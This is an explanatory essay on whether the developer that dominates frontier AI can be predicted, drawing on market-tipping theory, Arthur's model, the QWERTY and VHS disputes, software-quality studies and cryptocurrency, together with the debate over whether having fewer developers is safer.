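# Can anyone predict which developer will dominate frontier AI, and does it matter for safety?

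## What it means for one developer to dominate frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A handful of companies build most of them. In late 2026 the strongest models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, all American, with Chinese firms such as DeepSeek some way behind. Economists and investors want to know whether one firm will come to dominate a market like this, and whether an outsider could predict which one. People who study the dangers of advanced AI also ask whether the world is safer when one or two companies hold the most capable systems or when many do. Both debates use terms that economists developed while studying telephones, software and payment cards.

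### Frontier, developer, dominance

The frontier consists of the most capable models at a given time, so a model that was on it a year ago may be ordinary now. This makes the frontier hard to define in law. SB 53, a 2025 California bill on the largest AI models, uses a fixed threshold of computing power. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a "frontier model" is one whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (a one followed by 26 zeros). Anyone who has trained such a model, or started to, is a "frontier developer", and a "large" one if its revenue, together with that of its affiliates, passed $500 million the year before. A fixed threshold becomes outdated as computing gets cheaper, and the bill requires a yearly review of the definitions. The relative definition is more useful for the question of who dominates,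 since a firm can pass 10^26 operations and still be far behind the leader.

A developer, in the ordinary sense, is an organisation that trains its own frontier models. This excludes companies that only resell other organisations' models or build products on them, however many customers they have.

A developer dominates when its lead is so large and lasting that rivals no longer constrain it. A rough test is whether customers would switch to the second-best firm if the leader raised its prices or stopped improving its product. If they would, the leader is ahead but not dominant. Being ahead is common and can mean very little. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, ranked them on 27 October 2026 by a composite of nine evaluations covering office work, coding, science and general knowledge. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 58 points and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra second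 with 57. Three weeks later, at least three models ranked above Opus 5.5, including one from Anthropic.

Which developer leads also depends on what is measured, even within capability. In November 2026, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest overall score, but OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra beat it at controlling robots and building interactive 3D scenes, and OpenAI's models gave most of the best results for a given cost per task. The choice of tests can also change the size of a lead. When Artificial Analysis introduced a new version of its index in October, the gap between the best model and the best open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone may download and run) grew from 3 points to 12, presumably mostly because the tests changed rather than the models.

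Revenue is a separate measure of dominance. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), Anthropic took in about $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and OpenAI $10 billion, though the two companies have historically calculated revenue differently. You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI’s most important number*, report that Anthropic started 2025 well behind OpenAI, with revenue of $1 billion a year, but reached an annual rate of $65 billion by the end of July 2026, when OpenAI's was a little over $40 billion.

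Neither figure gives the number of users. A developer with a popular free chatbot can have the most users and still earn less than a rival that sells to businesses. Yet another company may have the most computing power. Three cloud companies held 74 percent of the world market for rented computing in 2023, according to *Artificial Intelligence markets*, a brief from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Google is one of the three, while Anthropic and OpenAI rent much of the computing they use. So a claim that a company "dominates AI" is incomplete unless it specifies capability, sales, users or computing power.

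### How a market comes to have one leader

The most ordinary reason is cost. A firm has economies of scale when each unit gets cheaper to supply as the firm supplies more. A chip factory costs billions before it produces its first chip, so a maker that sells ten times as many chips needs to recover only a tenth as much of that cost from each one. Training a frontier model is a similar up-front expense.

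A product has network effects when it becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. The telephone is the standard example of a direct network effect, because each new subscriber is someone else to call. An indirect network effect works through a second group. People bought Windows computers because many programs ran on them, and programmers wrote for Windows because many people had it. AI may have a similar effect, the data feedback loop, in which use of a model produces data that improves the model, which attracts more use.

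Switching costs are the money or effort a customer must spend again to change supplier. Examples include losing frequent-flyer points and having to learn a new program. Even breakfast cereal can have switching costs. Farrell and Klemperer (2007), in *Coordination and Lock-In*, the standard survey of the subject, cite a study of American households which found that people who changed cereal brands behaved as if the change cost them $3.43, more than the price of any of the cereals.

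Switching costs and network effects have different consequences. A switching cost ties customers to their own past purchases, while a network effect ties them to what other people buy. With switching costs alone, a large firm that has to charge everybody the same price will often prefer to keep prices high for its existing customers rather than cut them to win new ones. Newcomers then pick up the new customers, and Farrell and Klemperer point out that in such a market large shares tend to shrink and small ones to grow. Network effects push towards a single supplier, because buyers try to join whichever product they expect to win. Evidence that AI customers find it inconvenient to change supplier is therefore weak evidence that one supplier will end up with all of them.

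Multihoming, in which customers use several rival products at once, weakens both forces. Many shops accept several kinds of payment card and many people carry more than one, so a card network can be smaller than its rival and still be worth joining. Multihoming was more expensive for early American telephone users. The dominant Bell system refused to connect its lines to those of small independent companies, so some people subscribed to both.

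Where multihoming is rare and network effects are strong, a market can tip, meaning it passes a point after which it moves towards a single leader on its own. The usual example is home video. VHS and Betamax were incompatible cassette formats, and once rental shops became important, they stocked more films in the more popular format, studios released more films in it, and buyers chose their machines to match. Most countries settled on VHS, but Mexico, according to one 1991 account cited by Farrell and Klemperer, settled on Betamax.

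Dominance can lead to lock-in, where users stay with the leader even if a rival is better. The usual example is the QWERTY keyboard. Typists have learned it, schools teach it, and a person who learns another layout can no longer sit down at anyone's desk and type. Economists dispute whether any other layout is much better. They use the term path dependence when the winner owed its position to the order of early events, including chance ones.

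When a market will tip to one firm, sellers compete hard early on for the whole market, rather than for each sale over the life of the market as they ordinarily would. They often sell at a loss because the winner can raise prices later. Economists call this competition for the market, as opposed to competition in the market. Farrell and Klemperer write that competition between incompatible networks typically starts out unstable and sensitive to random events, then tips to monopoly, after which it is hard for new firms to enter.

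### Measuring concentration

Concentration is the degree to which a few firms hold most of a market. The usual measure is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, or HHI, which is the sum of the squared percentage shares of all the firms:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Suppose three developers hold 50, 30 and 20 percent of sales. The HHI is 2,500 + 900 + 400 = 3,800. A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, and a market of very many small firms scores close to zero. Squaring gives large firms extra weight, so the biggest firm in this example has half the sales but contributes about two thirds of the index. If the two smaller firms merged, the shares would be 50 and 50 and the HHI would rise to 5,000.

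American competition authorities generally consider a market moderately concentrated if its Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) is between 1,000 and 1,800, and highly concentrated if it is above 1,800. The US Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* gives the example of four firms with shares of 30, 30, 20 and 20 percent, which produces an HHI of 2,600. That is well above the threshold for high concentration, but the two largest firms are the same size and neither dominates. Forecasting a high HHI is therefore different from forecasting a dominant firm.

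The HHI also doesn't depend on which firm holds which share. If the firm with 20 percent swapped places with the firm with 50 percent, the HHI would still be 3,800, even if they swapped every year for a decade.

### Three forecasts that people run together

Someone who predicts that "AI will be winner-take-all and company A will win" is making at least two forecasts: that the market will concentrate and that company A will lead it. Usually they are also forecasting, without noticing, how long that lead will last.

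A prediction that one developer will dominate can be sound even if any prediction of which one is a guess. If two identical video formats go on sale on the same day, to buyers who each want whatever the majority has, the structure of the market makes it almost certain that one format will be gone in ten years. But nobody can predict which one better than a coin toss would.

A forecaster can be quite sure that one developer will dominate and still have little confidence about which one. Suppose, for illustration, that there is an 80 percent chance that the market tips to a single leader, that four developers are equally likely to be that leader, and that any leader has a 50 percent chance of still being ahead five years later. The probability that the market tips to company A and that A is still ahead five years later is then 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.5, or 10 percent. To do better, the forecaster needs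 a reason other than the theory of network effects to think the four developers' chances are unequal.

The AI market already gives some sign that the three do not always occur together. The OECD brief, with data to April 2026, calls the market for foundation models (the general models on which other products run) "highly oligopolistic", meaning that a few firms supply most of it. It also finds that technological leadership has changed hands repeatedly, and that a model typically stays on what the OECD calls the economic frontier for only a few months. That frontier consists of the best model available at each price, so a cheap, middling model can be on it. Rapid turnover there is therefore decent evidence that no firm has secured lasting control of the market as a whole, but weaker evidence about the most capable models, which raise most of the safety worries.

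### Where people disagree

People who agree that a market will concentrate can still disagree about whether anyone can predict the winner early. One of the two main camps holds that the winner is unknowable until late. If small early events decide which way a market tips, the information needed to predict the winner does not exist when a forecast would be useful, and by the time the leader is obvious the contest is over. The other camp holds that winners are visible early, from the quality of their products and their resources. The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, for instance, argue that product quality largely explains success in software. If they are right, someone who tested the products carefully could have picked many of the winners.

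There are three positions on whether having fewer frontier developers is safer. Those who think it is worry about race dynamics, the pressure on rivals to spend less time or effort on safety for fear of falling behind. They argue that a developer with a long lead, or a small group of developers that trust one another, could adopt pacing, which means slowing capability gains on purpose so that safety work can keep up. Those who prefer more developers worry that nobody would correct the mistakes of a developer with a long lead or check its power, and that nobody of comparable strength could stop it if its intentions turned out to be bad. A third group thinks the rules matter more than the number of developers, because five developers under strict, well-enforced law may be less dangerous than one under no law.

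These positions depend on different forecasts. The case for fewer developers holds only if the market concentrates, and the single-leader version also requires the lead to last long enough for a slowdown to be worthwhile. Neither version requires knowing who the leader will be. People who back a particular company because it seems the most careful do have to predict the leader, and that forecast has the weakest theory behind it. People who rely on rules need the least foresight about the market, but they have to assume that governments can write rules that remain effective whichever developer leads.

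## The view that the winner cannot be named in advance

The most careful argument for this view comes from the economist W. Brian Arthur, who asked what happens when two new technologies compete and each gets better as more people adopt it. His working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), starts with an island where cars arrive all at once. The drivers prefer neither side of the road, so at first they use both. Once one side happens to get far enough ahead, everyone else adopts it. An observer can be sure that all the islanders will end up on the same side, but to predict which one, the observer would need to know about small events such as a dog running into the road on the first morning.

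Four leading journals turned down Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989) over six years before it was published, according to the Santa Fe Institute's *W. Brian Arthur*. It has since become standard theory for technology markets.

### Arthur's model

In the model, technologies A and B compete for an endless line of buyers. Each buyer arrives once, takes whichever technology is worth more to them at that moment, and keeps it. Half of the buyers, whom Arthur calls R, prefer A. The other half, S, prefer B. Both types also get more out of a technology when more people have already adopted it. If nA people have chosen A so far and nB have chosen B, the payoffs are:

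| Buyer | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| R | aR + r × nA | bR + r × nB |
| S | aS + s × nA | bS + s × nB |

Here aR, bR, aS and bS are the buyer's own taste, with aR larger than bR and bS larger than aS. Each earlier adopter adds to the payoff by an amount r or s, depending on the type of buyer, and both amounts are positive.

Every buyer knows the current payoffs and chooses sensibly. Arthur also imagines an observer who knows the whole table and the proportions of the two types, which is far more than any real forecaster knows. The observer doesn't know only one thing, the order in which the buyers will arrive, so the next one is equally likely to be an R or an S. Arthur calls this unknown order "historical small events". The events only have to be too small for the observer to see, and needn't be truly random.

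Call A's lead d, so that d = nA − nB, which is negative when B is ahead. At first each buyer simply follows their own taste, so an R raises d by one and an S lowers it by one. But an S will give up B for A once

aS + s × nA > bS + s × nB, which is the same as d > (bS − aS) / s.

An R will give up A for B once

bR + r × nB > aR + r × nA, which is the same as d < −(aR − bR) / r.

Above the upper threshold everyone picks A, including S buyers, so A's lead can only grow. Below the lower threshold everyone picks B. The distance to each threshold is the strength of a buyer type's preference divided by the value of one more adopter, so stronger network effects move the thresholds closer together and lock-in happens sooner.

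Between the thresholds, each arrival moves d up or down by one with equal probability. This is a random walk, and it is bound to leave the band eventually, so the observer knows for certain that one technology will take the market. Suppose the thresholds are 20 buyers apart. Twenty R buyers in a row would carry A across the upper threshold from anywhere in between. Any given set of 20 consecutive arrivals has only about a one in a million chance of being all R, but in an endless line of buyers such a run is certain to occur eventually, and less extreme streaks usually end the contest much sooner.

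The observer knows much less about which one. Suppose each type prefers its favourite by 9.5 points and each earlier adopter adds one point. An S then switches to A when A is 10 buyers ahead, and an R switches to B when B is 10 ahead. Write k for that distance of 10, and p(d) for the probability that A wins from a lead of d. The next buyer is equally likely to move the lead up or down, so

p(d) = ½ p(d + 1) + ½ p(d − 1).

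Each value lies halfway between its neighbours, which means that the values form a straight line. The line starts at 0 when d = −k, where B has won, and reaches 1 when d = k, where A has won. Therefore

p(d) = (k + d) / 2k.

A's chance of winning is 10/20 (50 percent) with no lead, 15/20 (75 percent) with a lead of five, and 19/20 (95 percent) with a lead of nine.

The forecast therefore improves only as the lead grows, by five percentage points per buyer. Researching the buyers' tastes wouldn't help, because the observer already knows them. Waiting doesn't help by itself either, since A's chance is 75 percent whether it leads by 15 buyers to 10 or by 50 to 45. An observer who wants to be 95 percent sure has to wait until A is one buyer away from lock-in, when the forecast is of very little use.

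Early accidents in the order of arrival decide the outcome only when adoption makes a technology more attractive. Arthur also considers the same sequence of buyers choosing between two technologies that get worse with adoption, as hydroelectric power does when the good dam sites run out. Buyers then turn away from whichever technology is ahead, so the gap stays small and each technology's share settles at half the market whatever the order of arrival. If adoption makes no difference to the payoffs, the shares also settle at half, because the random arrivals average out.

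### How close the contest has to be

The 50 percent in this example depends on symmetry. If R buyers are more stubborn than S buyers, B might need a lead of 15 to win over R buyers, while A needs a lead of only 5 to win over S buyers. The observer can then calculate, before anyone buys, that A will win 75 percent of the time from a level start.

Unequal numbers matter even more. An online appendix, *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, includes the general formula for a walk that leans one way. From a level start, with thresholds at plus and minus k, it reduces to

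chance that A wins = 1 / (1 + (q/p)^k),

where p is now the share of buyers who prefer A and q the share who prefer B. If 51 percent prefer A and k is 10, A wins about 60 percent of the time. But if k is 100, A wins about 98 percent of the time. Weak network effects put the thresholds far apart, and a slight majority then has time to show itself. Strong network effects let the first few dozen buyers settle the matter. And if 55 percent of buyers prefer A, it wins 88 percent of the time even when k is 10.

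In the model, the winner is unpredictable only when the rivals are close in appeal and the feedback is strong. Someone who says that nobody can name the winner of a particular market is therefore claiming that both conditions hold there, and the theory alone is not evidence for either.

The kind of feedback in the market also matters. Arthur grants that if the benefits of adoption run out at some point, the two technologies can share the market. Kattuman and Lewis (2007), in *A Diagnostic for Lock-in*, explore a weaker form of feedback with an urn that holds one black and one white ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back, adds another of the same colour, and repeats this forever. The black share eventually settles, but it is equally likely to do so anywhere between zero and 100 percent, so there is only a one in five chance that either colour ends up with more than 90 percent.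 In a market like that, a forecaster can't even be confident that anyone will dominate.

Arthur also leaves out prices, strategy and waiting. Nobody owns A or B, so nobody can cut the price to attract the first buyers. In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, Liebowitz and Margolis argue that this omission largely explains the lock-in in a numerical example from the 1989 article. The first adopter gets 10 from A and 4 from B, but B improves faster and overtakes A after thirty adoptions. Buyers who look only at the current payoffs all choose A and get stuck with it. If somebody owned B and could see how good it would become, they could pay early buyers to take it and recover the money from later ones. They could afford to outbid A's owner because they would have more to gain.

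This is a good reply when people know which technology has more potential. It is much weaker when the two owners have similar prospects, because both can then afford the same subsidies. Buyers who look ahead don't necessarily make the winner easier to predict either. Arthur expects that where people want the same standard as everyone else, beliefs about what will prevail can become self-fulfilling "even if founded on very little", so a forecaster has to predict those beliefs as well as the product.

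### An experiment with parallel histories

A real market runs only once, so nobody can check whether a different order of events would have produced a different winner. Salganik, Dodds and Watts, at Columbia University, got round this by running the same market several times. In their *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), usually called the Music Lab experiment, 14,341 people, most of them from a website for teenagers, visited a site with 48 songs by bands they had never heard of. They could listen to a song, rate it from one to five stars, and then download it.

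Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers randomly assigned each of the rest to one of eight "worlds", where they also saw how many times earlier participants in the same world had downloaded each song. Every song started with zero downloads in each world. In the first of two experiments, the songs appeared in a grid in random order. In the second, they appeared in a single column with the most downloaded at the top, which made other people's choices much harder to ignore.

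Seeing the counts made success more unequal in all eight worlds of both experiments, and the ranked column made it more unequal than the grid did. Ormerod and Glass (2009), in *Predictability in an 'Unpredictable' Artificial Cultural Market*, who used the same data to look for a rule that picks out winners early, list the top song's share of downloads in each world:

| What participants saw | Share of the most downloaded song |
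|---|---|
| No download counts | 4 to 5 percent |
| Counts, songs in random order | 5 to 10 percent |
| Counts, most popular songs first | 13 to 19 percent |

An equal split among 48 songs would be about 2 percent each.

Success also became harder to predict. Salganik and colleagues measured this by the average difference in a song's market share between one world and another. The difference was larger when people could see the counts than when they couldn't, and larger again with the ranked column. The songs were identical and people were assigned to worlds at random, so a forecaster could not have predicted which world would favour which song by knowing more about either. The researchers suggest that experts in the music and film businesses are so bad at picking hits because taste alone doesn't determine what becomes popular, however well the experts may understand it.

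Quality still mattered. The researchers measured it by a song's popularity among people who had seen no counts, and better songs did better on average. The best songs never did very badly and the worst never did extremely well, but almost any other result was possible. A forecaster with perfect information about quality could have ruled out the worst songs with some confidence, but picking the winner from among the good ones would have been much harder.

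False information about popularity can have lasting effects too. *Leading the Herd Astray*, a follow-up with 12,207 participants, inverted the true popularity ranking and then let the market continue. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time.

Music Lab is good evidence that the order at the top can be partly a matter of luck, but it provides little evidence about dominance. Participants could download as many songs as they liked, a form of multihoming that probably helps explain why even the biggest hit had less than a fifth of all downloads. They took hints from one another but gained nothing by downloading the same song as everybody else, so the mechanism differs from the network effects in Arthur's model. The bands also couldn't rewrite a song that was doing badly, while a company that falls behind can improve its product or cut its price. On the other hand, the researchers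 expect social influence to be far stronger in real markets, where there is also advertising and press coverage.

### The keyboard dispute

The best-known example of an accidental winner is the QWERTY keyboard. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) describes how Christopher Latham Sholes, a printer in Milwaukee, rearranged the keys of an early typewriter to stop its type bars from jamming. Remington, an arms manufacturer, took over production in 1873. Sales were slow, and at the start of the 1880s there can't have been many more than 5,000 QWERTY machines in the United States. Rival companies soon had typewriters with no type bars to jam. Some of these used a keyboard called the Ideal, whose home row, DHIATENSOR, could spell over 70 percent of English words. But between 1895 and 1905, the main makers of typewriters without type bars began to offer QWERTY as well.

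David attributes this to touch typing, which was introduced in the late 1880s and used Remington's layout from the start. This created an indirect network effect. Each new QWERTY typist made QWERTY machines slightly more worth buying, and each new machine made QWERTY slightly more worth learning. Typists couldn't easily unlearn a layout, but manufacturers could change their keys quite cheaply, so the manufacturers switched. David thinks QWERTY's early lead was very small, and that expectations may have been enough to make it the standard. Like Arthur, he concludes that nobody could have predicted which keyboard would win.

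He also makes a bolder claim, that the industry standardised on "the wrong system". As evidence, he cites a rival layout that August Dvorak patented in the 1930s. According to US Navy experiments in the 1940s, the gain in speed covered the cost of retraining a typist within ten days.

Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, found "virtually no evidence" that QWERTY is worse. *Typing Errors*, their 1996 magazine version of the argument in Reason, describes their search for a Navy study comparing it with the Dvorak keyboard. The study was hard to find and turned out to be poor. Fourteen typists retrained on Dvorak machines went from 32 to 56 words a minute, a gain of 75 percent, while 18 typists given extra QWERTY training gained 28 percent. But the experimenters measured the Dvorak group's gain from the first test to the last, and the QWERTY group's from the average of the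 first four tests to the average of the last four. Averaging the first four tests was enough to cut the measured QWERTY gain by almost half. Dvorak, who owned the patent on his keyboard, was also the Navy's top expert on time and motion studies, and by one account ran the experiment himself.

A later test for the US government's General Services Administration had better controls. Ten typists switched to Dvorak and needed well over 25 days, at four hours a day, to get back to their old speed. They then kept training alongside ten QWERTY typists of similar skill, who improved faster. The sample was small, and the test addressed whether an office should retrain its existing typists, not which layout a beginner should learn. Other studies found differences of a few percent at most. A small advantage for Dvorak is hard to rule out, but the large one that made the story famous almost certainly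 doesn't exist.

Liebowitz and Margolis also disputed that QWERTY won by accident. In the popular version, a typing contest in Cincinnati in 1888 decided the outcome because the world's only touch typist happened to use a Remington. They found newspaper reports of many such contests in 1888 and 1889, with fast typists using several machines. Thomas Osborne won a championship at 126 words a minute on a Caligraph, which didn't have a QWERTY keyboard. They conclude that other keyboards competed with QWERTY and couldn't surpass it.

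That conclusion goes further than the evidence. The contests make it unlikely that one lucky win decided the outcome, but they don't show that QWERTY was better than its rivals. If anything, they suggest that several layouts were about equally good, and in Arthur's model small events decide the winner under those conditions.

### The videotape dispute

Videotape is a harder case for Arthur. He wrote in 1990 that VHS and Betamax started out at about the same time with roughly equal shares, that luck and "corporate maneuvering" tilted the market, and that nobody could have named the winner at the outset. But in Liebowitz and Margolis's account, Sony brought out Betamax in April 1975 and had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years. VHS machines went on sale there in the summer of 1977, were outselling Betamax within months, and were ahead by more than two to one by the middle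 of 1979. By 1984 every manufacturer except Sony had adopted VHS.

In this account, VHS won because of its playing time. Its cassette was larger and held more tape. The first Betamax could record for only one hour, too short for a film. When Betamax reached two hours, VHS went to four, and when Betamax reached five, VHS went to eight. The two formats were close in price and picture quality. *Consumer Reports* rated VHS better in two of its reviews and Betamax better in one, and called a fourth a draw.

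So the product that buyers preferred seems to have won, despite Betamax's early lead. VHS also won in Europe and Japan. These separate national markets are the closest equivalent here to Music Lab's parallel worlds, and if luck had decided the outcome, Betamax would probably have won more of them. Mexico, where it reportedly did win, looks like an exception. The comparison is loose, though, because the same manufacturers were selling the same machines everywhere.

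### A good winner can still be an unpredictable one

Liebowitz and Margolis mainly defend markets against the charge that they choose badly, which is a different question from whether anyone can predict the choice. They distinguish three possible results of an early accident. The market may settle on one of several equally good products, which does no harm. It may settle on a product that later turns out to be worse, although nobody could have known at the time. Or people may keep using a product that they know, or could have found out, is worse, even though they have a workable way to switch. Liebowitz and Margolis argue that there are no convincing examples of this third, avoidable kind of mistake. They accept that the harmless kind of accident happens, and that a theory of efficient choice can't predict which of several equally good options will win.

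When an accident decides which technology wins, the winner is equally hard to forecast whether or not it is the inferior one. Knowing that the better product will win doesn't help much either if nobody can tell early on which one that will be. Arthur's example is the car engine. Petrol seems to have gained its decisive edge over steam in North America between 1896 and 1898, when one or two petrol designs were temporarily ahead of the steam cars of the day. Manufacturers such as Ransom Olds switched to petrol, and the engineering effort followed. Arthur thinks steam might have been the better technology with the same development. Cowan makes a similar argument in *Nuclear Power Reactors*. He describes light water, the dominant technology in power reactors, as inferior to the alternatives and attributes its success largely to early adoption and heavy development.

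Liebowitz and Margolis object, in the case of electric cars, that nobody can refute this kind of claim, because nobody knows what engineers would have learned if they had developed the other technology. They are right that this makes the claim poor evidence of market failure, but the same ignorance is a problem for anyone who hopes to pick winners by testing products early. If people still can't say which engine would have been better after a century of development, a careful tester in 1896 couldn't have known either.

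The videotape case partly weakens the view that the winner cannot be named in advance. VHS tapes recorded for longer than Betamax tapes, and that difference mattered enough to overcome Betamax's two-year head start. RCA, which later sold VHS machines, had already said publicly that a home recorder needed at least two hours of tape. A forecaster who agreed could have doubted Betamax from the beginning. But Sony, which knew the business as well as anyone, thought buyers would care more about having a cassette the size of a paperback.

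## The view that winners show themselves early

If buyers reward the better product, as they seem to have done with videotape, anyone who can judge products has a way to pick winners. Tellis, Yin and Niraj (2009), in *Does Quality Win?*, tested this idea on 19 markets for personal computer products, mostly software, using data from 1982 to 1999. They chose computer products because strong network effects are supposed to be common there, and such effects should make it easiest for an inferior leader to survive.

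### Nineteen computer markets

To measure quality, Tellis and colleagues collected reviews from *PC Magazine*, *PC/Computing* and *PC World*, and from *Macworld* for Apple software. Two trained raters turned the wording of each review into a score of up to 10. The scores therefore reflect what an ordinary magazine reader could have known at the time.

In 17 of the 19 markets the lead in sales changed hands at least once, over an average of 9.3 years. The researchers also counted 34 cases in which one brand overtook another in sales, whether or not for first place. In 23 of these, the brand that moved up had overtaken its rival in quality in the same year or a few years earlier. In seven more, it had been the better product all along. The other four had no connection with quality.

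Sales took some time to follow the reviews:

| Challenger and leader | Challenger rated better | Challenger ahead in sales |
|---|---|---|
| WordPerfect and WordStar | 1985 | 1989 |
| Quicken and Managing Your Money | 1988 | 1990 |
| Excel and Lotus | 1989 | 1993 |
| Word and WordPerfect | 1991 | 1993 |

The average delay across the markets was 2.2 years. People replaced these programs about every three years, which probably explains most of the delay. Excel passed Lotus in the reviews in 1989, which gave readers four years' notice of the change in sales.

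Network effects also mattered, but Tellis and colleagues found that quality mattered more, and that the two reinforced each other. A network effect can spread the judgement of a careful minority. If some buyers read reviews and the rest copy their colleagues, the readers switch to the better program first. Some copiers switch once most of their colleagues have it, and other copiers then follow them. Network effects may also slow the change where people need to exchange files. The better spreadsheet took four years to win and the better network operating system five, compared with two for personal finance programs and one for web browsers.

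In the study, last year's quality score helped to predict this year's market share, but last year's share didn't help to predict quality. This suggests that reviewers weren't simply praising whatever sold.

Picking winners in advance is harder than these figures suggest, because they come from taking changes in sales and looking back for a cause, while a forecaster has to start from the reviews. In another 18 cases, one brand overtook another in quality but the order of sales stayed the same. Eight of these don't count against forecasting from reviews, because the brand that became better was already selling more. In four, the data may have ended before sales could change. In the other six, the brands were small or the advantage was brief, and a forecaster can't tell from a good review that an advantage will be brief.

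The researchers also built a statistical model that predicted changes in sales from earlier changes in quality. Overtaking a rival in quality roughly quadrupled a brand's odds of overtaking it in sales the following year. The model had a hit rate of 55 percent for an event that occurred only 34 times in 540 yearly observations. The researchers measured that rate on the same data they had used to build the model, and it is hard to interpret without the number of false alarms.

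Microsoft's ability to have its programs preinstalled on new computers could be a rival explanation for some of the results, and the study doesn't account for it. In eight of the markets the last leader was a Microsoft product, so somebody who had backed Microsoft everywhere would have picked eight winners without reading any reviews. Tellis and colleagues reply that Microsoft Money never caught up with Quicken, which had better reviews, but that is only one case. Word and Excel had better reviews than the programs they replaced, so their success fits both explanations.

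Being early gave little protection. WordStar, Lotus and the browser Mosaic all led their markets and then lost them. Tellis and colleagues call the advantage of pioneers a "popular myth" and credit Golder and Tellis, among others, with dispelling it in 1993. Data on surviving firms are especially misleading here because they omit every pioneer that went out of business.

Leaders held their position for an average of 3.8 years, according to the study, but this probably understates how long a lead lasts. The average for nearly every market is the number of years of data divided by the number of leaders, so a leader that was still ahead when the data ended is counted as if it had just lost. Spreadsheets, for example, had two leaders in 14 years, an average of seven years each, but Excel was still ahead when the data ended and stayed ahead for decades. The lead changed quickly while these markets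 were young, and in some of them it then stopped changing.

### When the early signs disagree

Buyers may also care about several things at once. In the late 1990s Nintendo's N64 games console was cheaper than Sony's PlayStation, but in June 1997 it had only 17 games and the PlayStation had 285. Chicago Booth's *Tipping the Balance* describes a model of this market in which the school's professors Dubé, Hitsch and Chintagunta varied how much buyers cared about the number of games. Nintendo's lower price eventually won it a bigger share if buyers cared only moderately, but Sony took about 83 percent of the market if they cared a great deal.

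The professors estimate that indirect network effects raised concentration in this market by at least 23 percentage points. A forecaster in 1997 could easily have compared the consoles' prices and counted their games. But to name the winner, they would also have needed to know whether price or the number of games mattered more to buyers, and which console buyers expected to have more games in the future, since such expectations can be self-fulfilling.

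### Watching the first sales

A forecaster can also ignore quality and watch what people choose. Ormerod and Glass looked in the Music Lab data for a rule that predicts winners this way. They reasoned that when people copy one another, a forecaster should be able to learn a lot about the final result from even a small early lead.

The rule uses only download counts. After each download, the observer divides the average number of downloads per song by the median, the count for the song in the middle of the ranking. The ratio stays close to 1 while the songs are about equally popular. When a few songs pull ahead, they raise the average but barely affect the median. For example, if five songs have 1, 2, 2, 3 and 7 downloads, the average is 3, the median is 2, and the ratio is 1.5. Once the ratio has been above 1.10 for two downloads in a row, the observer names the song in first place as the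 winner.

In four of the 18 worlds, a single song was ahead at that moment and went on to win. That is a success rate of 22 percent, compared with about 2 percent for picking one of the 48 songs at random. All four successes came from the eight worlds where participants saw the songs ranked by popularity, so the rule worked half the time when people influenced one another most. In these four worlds it picked the winner after 4 to 5 percent of all downloads, when the leading song had 7 to 13 downloads. In a few other worlds, the eventual winner was tied for first with up to five other songs. The rule failed in both worlds where people saw no counts.

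Ormerod and Glass chose the threshold of 1.10 after seeing these results, so they also tried the rule on two worlds they hadn't used. It picked the winning song in one and the second-place song in the other. This is encouraging, but two trials are too few to establish a hit rate.

Social influence therefore seems to have made the winner harder to predict before the first download but easier to predict soon afterwards. This is consistent with Arthur's model, in which only the size of the lead helps the forecaster. In a real market, however, nobody can tell when the first 5 percent of sales have been made, because nobody knows what the total will be. The experiment also used the same 48 songs throughout, while a real market leader may face a product that doesn't exist yet.

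### Bitcoin and its rivals

Cryptocurrencies are digital currencies without a central issuer. Their market ought to tip toward a single winner, because a currency becomes more useful as more people accept it. Gandal and Halaburda (2016), in *Can We Predict the Winner in a Market with Network Effects?*, followed the daily prices of Bitcoin, the oldest cryptocurrency, and six rivals from May 2013 to July 2014. If buyers believed Bitcoin would take the whole market, its price should have risen while the others fell, but if they saw the currencies as interchangeable investments, the prices should have moved together.

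Prices showed no clear pattern until late October 2013. For the next six months they moved together, and Bitcoin's rivals gained more. Bitcoin rose by 143 percent, while Litecoin, Peercoin and Namecoin each rose by more than 400 percent. In May 2014, Bitcoin began to rise while the others fell. Gandal and Halaburda couldn't identify the cause. By February 2016 all six rivals had lost at least two thirds of their value, and Bitcoin accounted for 93.5 percent of the value of all cryptocurrencies.

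Their earlier version of the study, *Competition in the Cryptocurrency Market* (2014), shows how misleading early data can be. Using prices up to February 2014, they concluded that winner-take-all forces had been dominant only at the beginning, and they didn't see the market tipping to one currency. With a few more months of data, they reached nearly the opposite conclusion.

Yet the simplest forecast, that the leader would stay in the lead, was right. Bitcoin had about 90 percent of the market's value throughout the period studied. Early prices were a poor guide to whether any other cryptocurrency would remain a serious rival.

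Judging the products wouldn't have helped predict the winner either. Litecoin confirmed transactions four times as fast as Bitcoin, and many people considered Novacoin, which appeared in 2013, the better currency. This is evidence against extending the software results to every market with network effects. A possible explanation is that a currency has almost no use without its network, while a better spreadsheet is useful even to someone who works alone.

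Adam Levine, the founder of the show *Let's Talk Bitcoin!*, wrote in September 2013 that he used to think Bitcoin had already won, but had come to believe that a substantially better product would almost always find a place. His old opinion looked like the better forecast for the next two and a half years, but the newer one has since become more plausible. Bitcoin's share was down to about 59 percent in November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Bitcoin (BTC) Share Falls One Percentage Point as Altcoin Gauge Reaches 48* (2026). It is still the largest cryptocurrency 17 years after its launch, but the market is much less concentrated.

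### What analysts forecast for smartphones

Lists of famous wrong predictions are poor evidence of how well people forecast, because few people collect the ordinary predictions that came true. These lists often include a remark attributed to Thomas Watson, the president of IBM, that there was a world market for maybe five computers. A fair score would have to include every forecast a person or firm had published, ideally with a probability for each.

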